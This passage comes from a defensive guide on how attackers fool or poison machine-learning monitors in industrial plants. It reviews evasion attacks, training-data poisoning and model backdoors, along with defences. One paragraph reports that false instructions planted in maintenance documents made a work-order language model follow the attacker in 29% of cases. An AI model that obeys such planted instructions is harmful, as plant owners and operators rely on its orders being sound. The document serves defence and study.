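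These errors differ greatly in cost. In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) assume $50,000 for a missed failure, $200 for an unnecessary maintenance job and $45 for the half-hour a planner spends reviewing a doubtful case. At those prices, ten missed failures cost $500,000 and ten unnecessary jobs cost $2,000, yet both count as ten errors in an accuracy score. An owner needs to use the plant's own prices, because a needless refinery shutdown costs far more than $200. Maintenance decisions often allow days for a second measurement, which is an advantage over intrusion detection, where a tank may already be overflowing.

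### How far a false reading may stray

Testers usually set a limit, written ε (epsilon), on how far the attacker may shift each reading. They first rescale every sensor's data by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which measures how much the readings typically vary. If *x* is a rescaled true reading and *x*′ the false one, the rule is

|*x*′ − *x*| ≤ ε for every sensor at every time step

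An ε of 0.015 therefore allows a shift of 0.015 standard deviations up or down. For a temperature sensor with a standard deviation of 2 °C, that is 0.03 °C, while an ε of 0.30 allows 0.6 °C. In the tank example, the level moves steadily between 1.40 and 2.00 m, so its standard deviation is about 17 cm, and the two limits allow 2.6 mm and 5.2 cm.

The limit is tighter for sensors whose readings vary little. If a reactor's temperature is controlled to a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, an ε of 0.015 allows a shift of only 0.0015 °C, which few industrial thermometers could register. A historian that stores temperatures to the nearest 0.1 °C would usually round such a shift away. Converting ε into physical units for each sensor therefore helps show whether a published attack could work in a real plant.

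### The Tennessee Eastman benchmark

The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993, and researchers still use it widely to compare diagnosis models. Its data covers 52 variables, including measurements and commands to equipment (Pal, Ray and colleagues, 2026, *A Compact CNN-Transformer Model for Robust Fault Diagnosis in Large-Scale Chemical Processes*). The plant recycles some of its material and has control loops that react to disturbances, so a fault in one place soon affects readings elsewhere.

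In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024) used this process to compare attacks and defences. Their version of the data has 28 fault types, with 100 simulated runs of each. They trained a simple two-layer network, a recurrent network and a convolutional network to classify windows of 32 time steps. With true readings, the networks' accuracies were 0.89, 0.91 and 0.90 respectively.

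The researchers then tried six attacks with limits of up to 0.30. The table shows the accuracy of the simplest network.

| Attack | Method | ε = 0.015 | ε = 0.06 | ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Shifts each value up or down by ε at random | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| One-step gradient | Uses the network's internals to find which direction increases its error, then shifts each value by ε that way | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
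| Multi-step gradient | Repeats the calculation in smaller steps | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| DeepFool | Moves the readings towards the nearest wrong class | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Carlini–Wagner | Searches for a small shift that causes an error | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Substitute model | Applies the one-step method to an imitation of the network | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

Random noise with an ε of 0.015 had no visible effect, while a one-step gradient attack of the same size cut accuracy from 0.89 to 0.60. The number of inputs helps explain the difference. A window contains 52 × 32 = 1,664 values. Suppose each value has the same small influence on the network's output. If the attack shifts every value so that it pushes the output in the same direction, the total effect is 1,664 times that of one shift. Random shifts mostly cancel out, so their total effect is typically √1,664, or about 41, times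 that of one shift. In this simplified case, the attack has about 41 times the effect of random noise of the same size.

The substitute-model attack is the most worrying for a plant, because the attacker needs only the network's inputs and outputs. An intruder who can read the historian may find both if it stores the diagnoses next to the readings. At the smallest limit, this attack reduced accuracy to 0.65, almost as low as the one-step attack did with full knowledge, and at the largest limit it reduced accuracy more. However, the substitute was a simple network like the target, which probably made it a good match.

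Slightly larger random noise also lowered accuracy. With an ε of 0.06, a shift of only 0.12 °C on the example temperature sensor, the recurrent network's accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.54, although it had been the most accurate network with true readings. Adding random noise takes no security expertise, so an owner can do it before paying for a test of deliberate attacks.

The benchmark reports only overall accuracy, so readers can't tell how many faults the networks classified as normal and how many they merely confused with other faults. The simple network's results for DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner are also identical at all 11 published limits, which suggests a copying error.

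Diagnosis models have become more accurate since then. Pal and colleagues reached 99.92% accuracy on the process with a network that combines convolution with attention, the mechanism behind large language models. They left out three faults that they considered undetectable and used 19 classes, so the figure isn't directly comparable with those from 2024. "Robust" in their title means that the network performs consistently across difficult faults, not that it resists false readings.

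### What the defences cost

Pozdnyakov and colleagues tested five defences and one combination of defences. The table shows the convolutional network's accuracy with true readings and under attack at ε = 0.30. The last column gives its lowest accuracy across all six attacks.

| Defence | True readings | One-step gradient | Multi-step gradient | Substitute model | Lowest of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
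| None | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Adversarial training, strongest variant | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Autoencoder | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Quantization, 32 levels | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Gradient regularization | Not reported | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Distillation | Not reported | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Adversarial training and quantization | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.42 |

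The strongest variant of adversarial training gave the most even protection. The researchers trained the network on equal amounts of normal data and data altered by multi-step attacks of many sizes. But accuracy on true readings fell from 0.90 to 0.77. Judged by accuracy alone, this defence would be worth using only if roughly one window in five were under the most damaging attack. An attacker will choose moments when errors do serious harm, so the real threshold is probably lower. Still, losing 13 percentage points of accuracy is a serious drawback for a plant that may never face such an attack.

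A milder variant, trained on one-step attacks with an ε of 0.1, kept accuracy at 0.90 on true readings but gave no protection against shifts of 0.05 or 0.2. A vendor who tests a defence only at the shift size used in training will therefore make it look much better than it is.

Quantization rounds each reading to one of a fixed number of levels. If the tank's 60 cm range had 32 levels, they would be about 1.9 cm apart. A shift of 2.6 mm would then usually disappear, but one of 5.2 cm would move the reading by two or three levels. The benchmark results fit this pattern. Against the one-step attack, accuracy was 0.81 at ε = 0.015 but only 0.29 at ε = 0.30. Rounding worked better against DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, with accuracies of 0.81 and 0.71 at the largest limit.

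In distillation, a second network learns to reproduce the first one's outputs in a softened form, with probabilities spread more evenly across the classes. It was the best defence against gradient attacks, but the substitute-model attack, which requires less knowledge, reduced accuracy to 0.26, lower than with no defence. Distillation hides the gradient that an attacker would follow, but the readings that deceive the network still exist and another method can find them. An owner should be suspicious of any defence that stops a well-informed attacker but not a poorly informed one.

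Gradient regularization, which penalises a network during training if small input changes have a large effect, helped only against small shifts and random noise. At the largest limit, the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced the regularized network's accuracy to 0.05 and the unprotected network's to 0.19.

The combination used the mild form of adversarial training and rounded readings to 256 levels. Its accuracy was 0.89 on true readings, but at ε = 0.30 it fell to 0.74–0.76 under five of the attacks and to 0.42 under the multi-step attack. An attacker who knows the network's internals could use the multi-step attack, so the combination is more useful against less informed attackers. It also did worse on the simplest network, where the substitute-model attack reduced accuracy to 0.52.

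For the autoencoder defence, the researchers first passed the readings through a network that tries to remove false shifts, then retrained the diagnosis model on the cleaned data. They thought better autoencoders might reduce the loss of accuracy. *A Physics-Aware Latent Diffusion Framework for Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) suggests that more advanced cleaning can do so, at least in steel forming. It combines a diffusion model, a network that reconstructs data by removing noise step by step, with a simulation that penalises physically impossible results. The tests used four weeks of production data from more than 40,000 steel bars, and the attacks shifted readings by 1–3% of their physical range. Cleaning raised a quality-control model's accuracy under attack from 61.0% to 81.5%, while its accuracy with true readings stayed at about 93%. The paper also notes that attackers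 who account for the cleaning step can defeat this kind of defence.

### Physical limits and single-variable attacks

The Tennessee Eastman benchmark gives the attacker too much freedom. Every variable, including the equipment commands, can change at every time step, and the false values don't have to be consistent with one another. A reading can also have a different false value in each of the 32 overlapping windows that can contain it. With the same freedom at ε = 0.30, an attacker could raise the tank's level reading by 5.2 cm in one second and lower it by 5.2 cm in the next. The reading would then change about 200 times as fast as the water level normally does, and a simple rate-of-change rule would catch it.

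Adding physical limits makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) found that limits on how variables may change significantly hindered attacks that didn't account for them, but its own method, which did, still succeeded.

Power grids are a similar case. According to *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026), early studies copied their attacks from image recognition, where an attack only has to make the model give a wrong answer. In a grid, the false readings must also obey the laws of electricity and cause the damage the attacker wants, which creates a trade-off between the attack's effect and its chance of staying hidden. Researchers have nevertheless adapted the Carlini–Wagner method to get past the standard check for bad data.

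An attacker may not need to alter many variables either. The attack in *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense* (Zhuo, Shardt and Ge, 2022) changed only one variable at a time and didn't use the model's internals. On Tennessee Eastman data, its success rate was close to that of a leading gradient attack that could change every variable and used the model's internals. On data about faults in steel plates, it was even higher. Adversarial training against the one-variable attack defended the models efficiently and also improved their accuracy. The loss of accuracy that Pozdnyakov and colleagues found therefore isn't inevitable, although this defence addresses a much narrower threat.

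A test can limit both the number of inputs an attacker alters and the size of each change. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) does this for neural networks used in place of slower simulations of heat and coolant flow in a nuclear plant. The attacker could alter 1, 3, 5 or 10 of 102 inputs, each by at most one standard deviation. The researchers attacked 310 test cases at each of these four settings on four types of network, for 4,960 attacks in total. One standard deviation is more than 60 times the smallest shift in the Tennessee Eastman benchmark, but the paper argues that changes to so few inputs would usually pass a statistical outlier check.

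### Vibration and a factory fan

Models that diagnose faults in rotating machinery often rely on vibration data, because a damaged bearing changes how the machine vibrates. Chen and Yan (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, tested six neural networks on a widely used set of bearing recordings. All six were more than 99% accurate on unaltered data. A multi-step gradient attack designed to cause any wrong diagnosis, rather than a particular one, succeeded in 92% to 99.95% of cases, depending on the network.

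Many of those successes would do little harm. The data has one normal class and nine fault classes, which combine three damaged parts of the bearing with three sizes of damage. An attack counts as successful if the model identifies the right part but the wrong size, even though the maintenance crew would probably replace the bearing anyway. When Chen and Yan required a particular wrong answer, attacks succeeded between 0 and 31% of the time against five networks and 96.5% of the time against the sixth. Making a faulty bearing look normal was especially difficult because the two kinds of signal differ so much. A saboteur would want this error most, so testers should report it separately.

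The false signals were also larger than the paper suggests by calling them imperceptible. By its own measure, the signal added in the multi-step attacks had roughly an eighth to a quarter of the original signal's energy. People can't judge a vibration trace by eye as they can a photograph, but a simple check of total vibration energy might detect the difference.

The five resistant networks all normalised their data internally, rescaling values to a common mean and spread. Adding a normalisation layer to the vulnerable network made it more resistant, and removing normalisation from the others made them less resistant. Adding the layer is easy to try, but Chen and Yan tested it only against two standard gradient methods, so it may hide the gradient much as distillation does.

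They also assumed full knowledge of the networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Condition-Based Maintenance Capabilities* (2021) used the same recordings to study an attacker who instead trains a substitute model. *RES-HD* (2022) took a similar approach to fault diagnosis and tested a defence based on hyperdimensional computing, which represents data as very long vectors.

An attacker with access to the machine can deceive a monitor without altering any data. Bezyrgiannidis, Polymeropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities*, tampered with a fan at a working fibre plant in Greece during scheduled production stops. Their models could classify the fan as operating normally or as having a bearing fault, an unbalanced impeller (the fan's rotating part) or a cracked support. The table gives the most common diagnosis from the model that had performed best on ordinary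 faults.

| Tampering | Most common diagnosis | Share | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration sensor moved 5 mm and turned 15° | Normal | 50.4% | The sensor stays in the wrong place |
| One motor mounting bolt loosened | Cracked support | 66.9% | The crew looks in roughly the right place |
| New bearing fitted off-centre on a worn shaft | Normal | 68.7% | A real defect goes unnoticed |
| Bearing cap loosened | Bearing fault | 61.2% | The crew looks in the right place |
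| Magnet attached to the impeller | Unbalanced impeller | 89.3% | The diagnosis is correct |

Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues measure a model's weakness by taking the largest share for each of the five kinds of tampering and averaging them. This model's average is 67%, and they treat a lower figure as better. But a magnet on the impeller does unbalance it, so the model's best answer raises its average the most. The badly fitted bearing is a much more serious failure. Careless maintenance could also cause it, so this test is worthwhile even at a plant with no reason to fear sabotage.

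As a defence, the researchers retrained only the final stage of this model, using labelled examples of the five kinds of tampering. To find out whether this protects the model more generally, a tester would have to try a sixth kind that is absent from its training data.

### Remaining-life prediction

Much of the research on failure prediction uses NASA data from simulated jet engines. Each engine runs until it fails, and the model estimates how many operating cycles the engine has left. *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things and Deep Learning* (2019) compared the effects of continuous and intermittent false data on three kinds of neural network.

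A year later, Mode and Hoque (2020) applied gradient attacks to the same kinds of network in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)*. With true readings from 37 engines, the typical error was between 5.8 and 7.9 cycles. A one-step attack with an ε of 0.3 increased it by 194% to 234%, and a multi-step attack by 394% to 451%. The multi-step attack raised the most accurate network's error from 5.8 cycles to about 31.5. False readings designed for a different network, the convolutional one, raised it to 24.1 cycles.

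Mode and Hoque call a shift of 0.3 stealthy, but they don't define the scale of their normalised readings. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, the attacker could change each reading by 30% of the sensor's range.

An average error also doesn't show whether the estimates were too high or too low. In one case, the attack lowered the convolutional network's estimate of remaining life from 132 to 78 cycles, which would bring maintenance forward. In another, a network's estimate stayed almost flat for 129 cycles while the engine was wearing out, which could lead an engineer to do nothing. A useful test would report how often the model's estimate for a failing engine is above the plant's threshold for action, and how often its estimate for a healthy engine is below it.

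Arunkumar and colleagues did this in November 2026. They considered an engine healthy if it had more than 60 cycles left and critical if it had fewer than 25. Their attacker worked out one pattern of false shifts in advance and added it to every window of readings, so the attack needed no calculation while the engine was running. The pattern changed the predictions by 65 cycles on average and triggered unnecessary maintenance in 70.2% of healthy windows. On another set of simulated engines, with six operating conditions, the same kind of attack triggered it in only 4.9%.

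They then compared four defences, first against the fixed pattern and then against an attacker who knew each defence and adapted to it.

| Defence | Healthy windows with a false alarm, fixed pattern | Healthy windows with a false alarm, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Outlier detector | 0% | 50.4% |
| Rejection of uncertain predictions | 23.5% | 92.5% |
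| Physics check | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The outlier detector, which flags unusual combinations of readings, stopped the fixed pattern completely, but the adaptive attacker still caused false alarms in half of the healthy windows. Adversarial training failed in much the same way. In a test with only the fixed pattern, the outlier detector would have ranked above the physics check.

The physics check relies on remaining life falling by one cycle for each cycle of operation unless the engine is repaired. It takes the last 30 predictions it accepted, subtracts from each the number of cycles that have passed since, and uses the median as its expected value. If an engine should have about 80 cycles left and the model predicts 20, the check sends the case to a person. It sent 2.7% of windows with true readings to a person.

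A patient attacker can get around this check by lowering the predictions gradually, because each accepted prediction becomes part of the history used to check the next one. In a worst-case calculation, an attacker who could choose the best false value at every step caused false alarms in 63.8% of healthy windows. Resetting the history after a human inspection every 25 cycles reduced this to 48.0%. Inspections every 50 cycles were too rare to help, with false alarms in 65.5% of healthy windows.

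Making an engine look healthier was harder than making it look worn. In a typical window, the attacker could lower the prediction by 67 cycles but raise it by only 9. Even so, the patient attacker could make a critical engine appear to need no action in 22.1% of critical windows, and the physics check didn't reduce this figure. At the researchers' prices, one missed failure costs as much as 250 unnecessary jobs, so making engines look healthier could easily cause a greater loss than making them look worn, even though the percentage is lower.

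An attacker can also use the defence to overload the maintenance staff. False readings designed to fail the physics check sent 96.1% of cases to a person. At that rate, 1,000 such cases would lead to 961 reviews, or about 480 hours of work at half an hour each. The extra reviews would at least be obvious, and a sudden rise across many machines would point to an attack or a shared data fault.

Arunkumar and colleagues designed the check for plants where a large language model reads the prediction and issues the work order. In these plants, an attacker can also target the language model. When they planted false instructions in the maintenance documents, the language model ordered the action the attacker wanted in 29% of cases, even with a defensive prompt. A fixed rule that compared each order with the predicted remaining life stopped all of these attempts. It couldn't help when the prediction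 itself was false, and it didn't protect other parts of the order, such as part numbers.

### When fault tolerance hides an attack

A plant's protection against faults can make false readings harder to find. Engineers often design control systems to keep working when a sensor fails by using fault masking, such as ignoring small deviations or replacing suspicious values. Using Tennessee Eastman data, *Fault Tolerance vs. Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) found that masking kept operation stable but significantly reduced the recall of attack detection. Faults and attacks also produced very similar data, which made them harder to tell apart.

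Suppose the tank has a second level sensor and the PLC switches to it whenever the main one behaves oddly. If an intruder falsifies the main reading, the PLC switches to the backup and the pump still stops at 2.00 m. But if the historian stores only the level that the PLC used, the false reading never reaches the monitor. The intruder can then keep experimenting, or wait until the backup sensor is out of service.

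Removing the masking would make the plant less reliable, so it is better to record both raw readings and every switch between them, and give the monitor all of this data. A simple rule can then raise an alarm if the two levels differ by more than 5 cm for over a minute. *A Robust Hybrid Framework Combining Deductive Temporal Logic and Machine Learning* (Mehrpouyan, 2025) combines rules of this kind, which specify how values may change over time, with a learned model to detect both faults and attacks. The rules give alarms that operators can understand, but they work less well with many variables or new kinds of anomaly, which the learned model is meant to help with.

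## Protecting the training data

In the tests described so far, the attacker changed the inputs to a model that had already been trained. Most models are later retrained, because pumps wear, customers use more water in summer, and factories start making new products. CISA's AI guidance advises owners to keep updating their models with new data. But an intruder who has altered the recent data can use the next update to train the model to treat sabotage as normal.

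A detector can stop working if it is never retrained, so refusing to retrain isn't a practical way to protect the training data. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, cite two datasets recorded at different times on the same test plant. A detector trained on the older data was useless on the newer data until researchers retrained it.

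### Telling poisoning from honest change

If the tank's pump wears until it takes 22 minutes instead of 20 to raise the level from 1.40 to 2.00 m, the change is real drift, and the model should learn it. If an intruder falsifies the readings to show the same slowdown, the model learns a false fill time, which is poisoning. As with the frozen level reading, the historian may hold the same rows in both cases. Old records can also contain an attack that nobody noticed or labelled, and a model trained on them will treat it as normal.

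*AI Data Security* (2025), by the NSA and five other agencies, offers a rule of thumb that gradual changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones an attack. The rule may catch a careless intruder, but an owner who followed it would mistake the attack studied by Kravchik and colleagues for drift. That attacker had to move gradually because the detector learned only from readings that raised no alarm.

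Drift detectors don't solve this problem. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested one on network data from internet-connected devices. When the attacker flipped labels, none of the alarms coincided with a poisoned record. When the attacker added noise instead, few did; in one such test, it was one alarm out of 24.

### Attacks hidden in old records

In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when attack data gets into supposedly clean records. They trained 11 detectors on normal SWaT data, then retrained them with attack readings added, in amounts from 1% to 10% of the normal data. At one reading a second, 1% of the main training set is about 46 minutes of attacks added to 77 hours of normal operation.

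The table shows nine of the detectors. The last column is calculated from the largest loss in any of the tests.

| Detector | F1, clean training data | Lowest F1, contaminated data |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor (compares local densities) | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Angle-based detector | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.20 |
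| One-class support vector machine | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| PCA | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Histogram-based detector | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Isolation forest (random decision trees) | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The LSTM autoencoder scored best with clean training data, but 1% contamination halved its score. Detectors that compare each reading with its nearest neighbours in the training data did even worse. This makes sense, because once the training data contains an attack, a similar attack has close neighbours and no longer looks unusual.

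The test probably exaggerates this effect. For every detector except the LSTM autoencoder, Ozbek and colleagues split the data at random rather than by date, so the test data included near-copies of the training readings. The results therefore apply mainly to an attacker who repeats an attack already in the records. However, the researchers set every alarm threshold using correctly labelled data, which favoured the detectors. A plant with an undetected attack in its history might not have such data.

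PCA's stability is another reason to use it as a baseline, but it doesn't prove that PCA can resist a skilled attacker. Ozbek and colleagues added existing attack readings to the training data rather than designing poisoned data for each detector, and they cite earlier work that distorted PCA-based detectors specifically. Adding random noise to normal records had little effect on any detector, but they tried only one noise level.

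### Flipped labels

Fault-diagnosis models and other classifiers also depend on labels, which an attacker can change without altering any readings. In *Adversarial Attacks on Supervised Energy-Based Anomaly Detection in Clean Water Systems*, Moradpoor, Abah and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of attack on a simulated water-chlorination plant. They trained two classifiers on 96,000 records and tested them on 24,000, about half of which were attacks.

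Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, missed 12 attack records when trained on correct labels. It missed 9,683 after targeted flipping, which reversed the labels of the records furthest from the model's dividing line, and 11,993 after random flipping. A support vector machine missed none when trained on correct labels, 9,274 after targeted flipping, and every attack record after random flipping.

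The researchers flipped between 0 and 70% of the labels but don't state which share produced these counts. Random flipping did little harm until it reached about half of the labels, presumably because most were still correct. Beyond half, a two-class model learns to give the opposite answer, which would explain why it missed every attack. An intruder who can rewrite most of the labels could do almost anything to the model, so the larger number is less worrying than it looks. The paper is also slightly inconsistent, because 11,993 is the number of normal records in the test set, which had 12,007 attack records.

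Targeted label flipping is the greater concern because it did harm when a smaller share of the labels was flipped, and it mainly increased missed attacks. Random flipping mainly increased false alarms, which staff are more likely to notice. In a plant, labels often come from maintenance records, so those records need as much protection as the data historian.

### Teaching a detector to accept sabotage

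In their 2019 study, Kravchik and Shabtai found it hard to falsify a reading so that it harmed the process without raising an alarm. In the 2022 study, the attacker had the same position, between the sensor and the PLC, but the detector retrained on recent data. The attacker could therefore change what the detector accepted before starting the real attack.

The detector was an autoencoder that raised an alarm when the largest gap between any signal and its reconstruction stayed above a threshold for a whole detection window. The attacker controlled one sensor, had its past readings and knew the model's design and settings. The attacker introduced false readings a small step closer to the planned attack, waited for the detector to retrain, and repeated this. Each step had to pass without an alarm, and the detector still had to accept normal operation.

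The table shows how many poisoning samples the simpler of two methods needed. Each sample covers at least one full cycle of the process. The columns give the length of the sequence the model examined, in time steps.

| Planned attack | 2 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT 7: false high level, tank runs empty | 1 | 1 | 6 | 15 |
| SWaT 36: false low level, tank overflows | 1 | 2 | 35 | 32 |
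| SWaT 31: false low level, tank overflows (stricter threshold) | 11 | 31 | 29 | 39 |
| SWaT 16: slowly falling level reading, tank overflows (stricter threshold) | 3 | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| BATADAL: false low level, tank overflows | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| WADI: false reading, too much chemical added | 1 | 2 | 3 | Failed |

Many of the attacks needed few samples. But the detector retrained after each one, so at a plant that retrains weekly, an attack that needs 39 samples could take nine months. In that time, normal drift in the data might reverse the attack's effect, or an operator might notice the attack. Retraining less often would slow the attacker further. The detectors were small, with only three or four signals related to each attack, so the results may not apply to a monitor that covers a whole plant.

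Kravchik and colleagues also tried to force a shutdown in a running simulation of the Tennessee Eastman plant, which could react to the false readings. All four planned attacks succeeded with 4 to 11 poisoning samples. Poisoning reduced the number of alerts to zero for three of the attacks, which had previously triggered between 73 and 276 each. For the fourth, it reduced the number from 349 to 71, which came too late to be useful.

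The attack also took a lot of preparation in the simulation. The control loops reacted to the poisoned data, and their reaction could set off an alarm or shut the plant down too soon. The researchers therefore had to train one model to predict the plant's response and another to predict a shutdown, using data from many simulated attacks. An attacker without a good simulator would have to experiment on the real plant.

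Three changes made poisoning harder. The first was lowering the alarm threshold, which usually allowed a gap of 20% of a signal's range but could have been as low as 5% on SWaT without false alarms. The second was using longer sequences. Going from 1 to 40 steps lowered the average F1 only from 0.846 to 0.824. The third was running two detectors with different sequence lengths and letting either one raise the alarm. For one simulated attack, the number of poisoning samples needed rose from 5 and 8 for the separate detectors to 62 for the pair. This is promising, but the researchers tested the pair only on artificial signals and with one method.

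The attacker's imperfect knowledge of the detector protected it less than the paper suggests. The researchers tested whether poisoned data still worked when the detector used a different training algorithm, and they report success rates of 40% and 28%. Their table shows 13 and 9 successes out of 16, or 81% and 56%, so the text seems to count the 16 cases twice. Poisoned data made for the autoencoder never hid an attack from a convolutional network, although it did reduce the network's error.

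### A threshold that creeps upward

A simpler invented example shows why checking each update separately isn't enough. The tank's detector starts with a threshold of 0.001 and sets a new one each week from the latest data. An intruder makes the readings slightly odder every week, always staying below the alarm, so that each retraining raises the threshold by 1%. After *n* weeks it is

θₙ = 0.001 × 1.01ⁿ

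A value that rises 1% a week is about 68% higher after 52 weeks (1.01⁵² ≈ 1.68). An engineer who investigates only weekly changes above 5% would miss this increase.

The owner keeps the first approved model and its threshold as a frozen reference and compares every update with it to expose the creep. The last column below shows how far the level reading can be from the model's reconstruction without an alarm, assuming that the other two sensors behave normally, the reconstructions don't change, and the scale covers the 60 cm between the pump's two marks.

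| Week | Threshold | Change since last week | Change from reference | Largest hidden level gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00100 | – | – | 3.2 cm |
| 1 | 0.00101 | 1% | 1% | 3.2 cm |
| 10 | 0.00110 | 1% | 10.5% | 3.3 cm |
| 26 | 0.00130 | 1% | 30% | 3.6 cm |
| 52 | 0.00168 | 1% | 68% | 4.2 cm |

If the owner investigates any threshold more than 10% above the reference, they will discover the creep in week 10. The hidden gap grows by only about 31% in a year because the detector squares it. The frozen level reading in the first tank example, which produced an error of about 0.0076, would still raise an alarm until week 204. But retraining can also change the model's reconstructions, as in the study by Kravchik and colleagues, and the detector can then start missing an attack much sooner.

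The owner should therefore compare the two models' alarms on current data as well as their thresholds. If the reference raises alarms that the updated model doesn't, either the plant has changed or somebody has changed the data. The comparison can't distinguish between these, so someone has to find a reason for the difference, such as a work order for a new pump, and confirm it by measurement. Replacing the reference every year without this check would make the 68% permanent.

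### Controls, from recording to rollback

The first control is a provenance record, which shows where each piece of training data came from and who has changed it. NSA recommends a signed log that people can add to but not rewrite, along with cryptographic hashes, short codes that reveal any later change to a file. If the database fails its check before a training run, the owner should stop the run and audit the data. However, a hash shows only that a reading has not changed since the system recorded it. If an intruder falsified the level before it reached the PLC, the record will contain the false value and the hash check will not detect it.

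Few people should be able to alter the historian, the labels, the training software or the stored models. CISA adds that owners should know where their training data is and how vendors access it, especially from abroad or through a cloud service. It also prefers designs that push data out of the plant network, so that the training system doesn't need a permanent inbound connection. Access limits don't prevent falsified sensor readings, and they can't stop an employee from misusing legitimate access.

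The third control is a protected reference dataset that nobody uses for training. It should cover every mode of operation and come from periods when technicians checked the sensors by hand. The owner can use it to set thresholds and to compare each update with the frozen model. It will go out of date as the plant changes, and it may be contaminated from the start if an intruder was already present when the data was collected. Automatic cleaning of the training data is a weak substitute for this dataset. NSA recommends removing suspicious records before training, but gradual poisoning is designed not to look suspicious, and cleaning may also remove rare but genuine events such as a start-up.

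After each retraining, the owner should replay known attacks and staged faults and record the margin by which the monitor detects each one. In the creep example, the error from the frozen level is 7.6 times the threshold at first and 4.5 times after a year. A pass-or-fail test would miss this decline because the monitor detects the frozen level both times. Replay can miss poisoned data meant to hide an attack that isn't among those replayed, because the attacker will try to leave the monitor's response to everything else unchanged.

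A person should then approve the update before it goes into service, preferably someone who didn't prepare it. The reviewer needs the comparison with the frozen reference, the replay margins and an explanation for every large change. Weekly retraining means 52 approvals a year, which can easily become a formality. If the plant changes slowly enough, quarterly retraining would leave more time for each review.

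Rollback means returning to an earlier model, together with its threshold, settings and training data. CISA advises owners to define a known good state, so that they know when to restore from a backup. Choosing how far back to go is difficult. If the poisoning began 30 weeks ago, last week's model is poisoned too, so the owner needs to keep copies for longer than a slow attack is likely to last. An older model also won't reflect legitimate changes made since it was trained, and may raise more false alarms. Rollback doesn't remove the intruder, who can start again at the next retraining.

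### Hidden triggers and supplied models

A model can also be poisoned before the vendor delivers it. The most difficult case is a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker builds into the model during training. The model works normally until its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and then gives the answer the attacker chose.

Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, built a backdoor into a model that finds voltage faults in a simulated power network. On data without the backdoor's trigger, the model's accuracy was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for a clean version. A buyer would struggle to notice the difference, because a test with 500 cases has a margin of error of about three percentage points and the buyer has no clean version to compare. When the researchers added the trigger, the model often classified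 faults as normal. They report that the attack succeeded with 10% of the training data poisoned and worked better with more. Their attacker also took part in the training, so the study is mainly a warning about suppliers.

Backdoors in forecasting models pose a similar risk to failure prediction. According to *BadTime* (2025), earlier attacks could control forecasts of up to 12 time steps, while its own method reached 720. With hourly readings, 720 steps is 30 days, the same as the warning time in CISA's generator example. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated the trigger from the false forecast in time, so an investigator who examines only the readings just before the forecast goes wrong might miss the cause. *Mind the Intention* (2026) designs backdoors to disrupt the operation of a power distribution network, which matters more to an owner than the size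 of the forecasting error.

Defences are at an early stage. *TimeGuard* (2026) changes how a forecasting model trains so that it is less likely to learn a backdoor. Its main tests assume that the attacker controls only the dataset, so they don't cover an attacker who controls the whole training process, such as a dishonest vendor.

Owners may increasingly buy models whose training data they never see. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using TimesFM, a general forecasting model, as a ready-made attack detector. This avoids training on the plant's own records, which an intruder may have poisoned, but the owner has to trust the supplier's data instead.

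NSA advises buyers to require formal certification that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. This has limited value because an honest vendor can certify a model without knowing that it has a backdoor. CISA suggests asking the vendor for a list of the product's software components, and asking where it hosts its models and whether the product can work without a constant internet connection. The contract should also prevent the vendor from updating the model without the owner's approval, since a silent update would bypass the replay tests and could make rollback impossible.

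The owner can run a supplied model on the protected reference dataset and compare its answers with those of a simple model trained on site. This may reveal poor training or crude poisoning, but it is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the owner doesn't know which trigger to try. To use a backdoor, the attacker must get its trigger into the live readings. Authenticating messages from the sensors makes that harder, even if the owner can't inspect the model.

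## Checks that do not rely on the learned model

Testing and careful retraining can make a monitor harder to deceive, but skilled attackers still got past most of the models in published tests. An owner can limit the harm with checks that work even when the model is wrong. Each check assumes that some part of the plant is out of the attacker's reach.

### Physical consistency rules

A physical consistency rule compares readings that the laws of physics tie together. In a tank with straight sides and a base of area *A*, the level at time *t* should be

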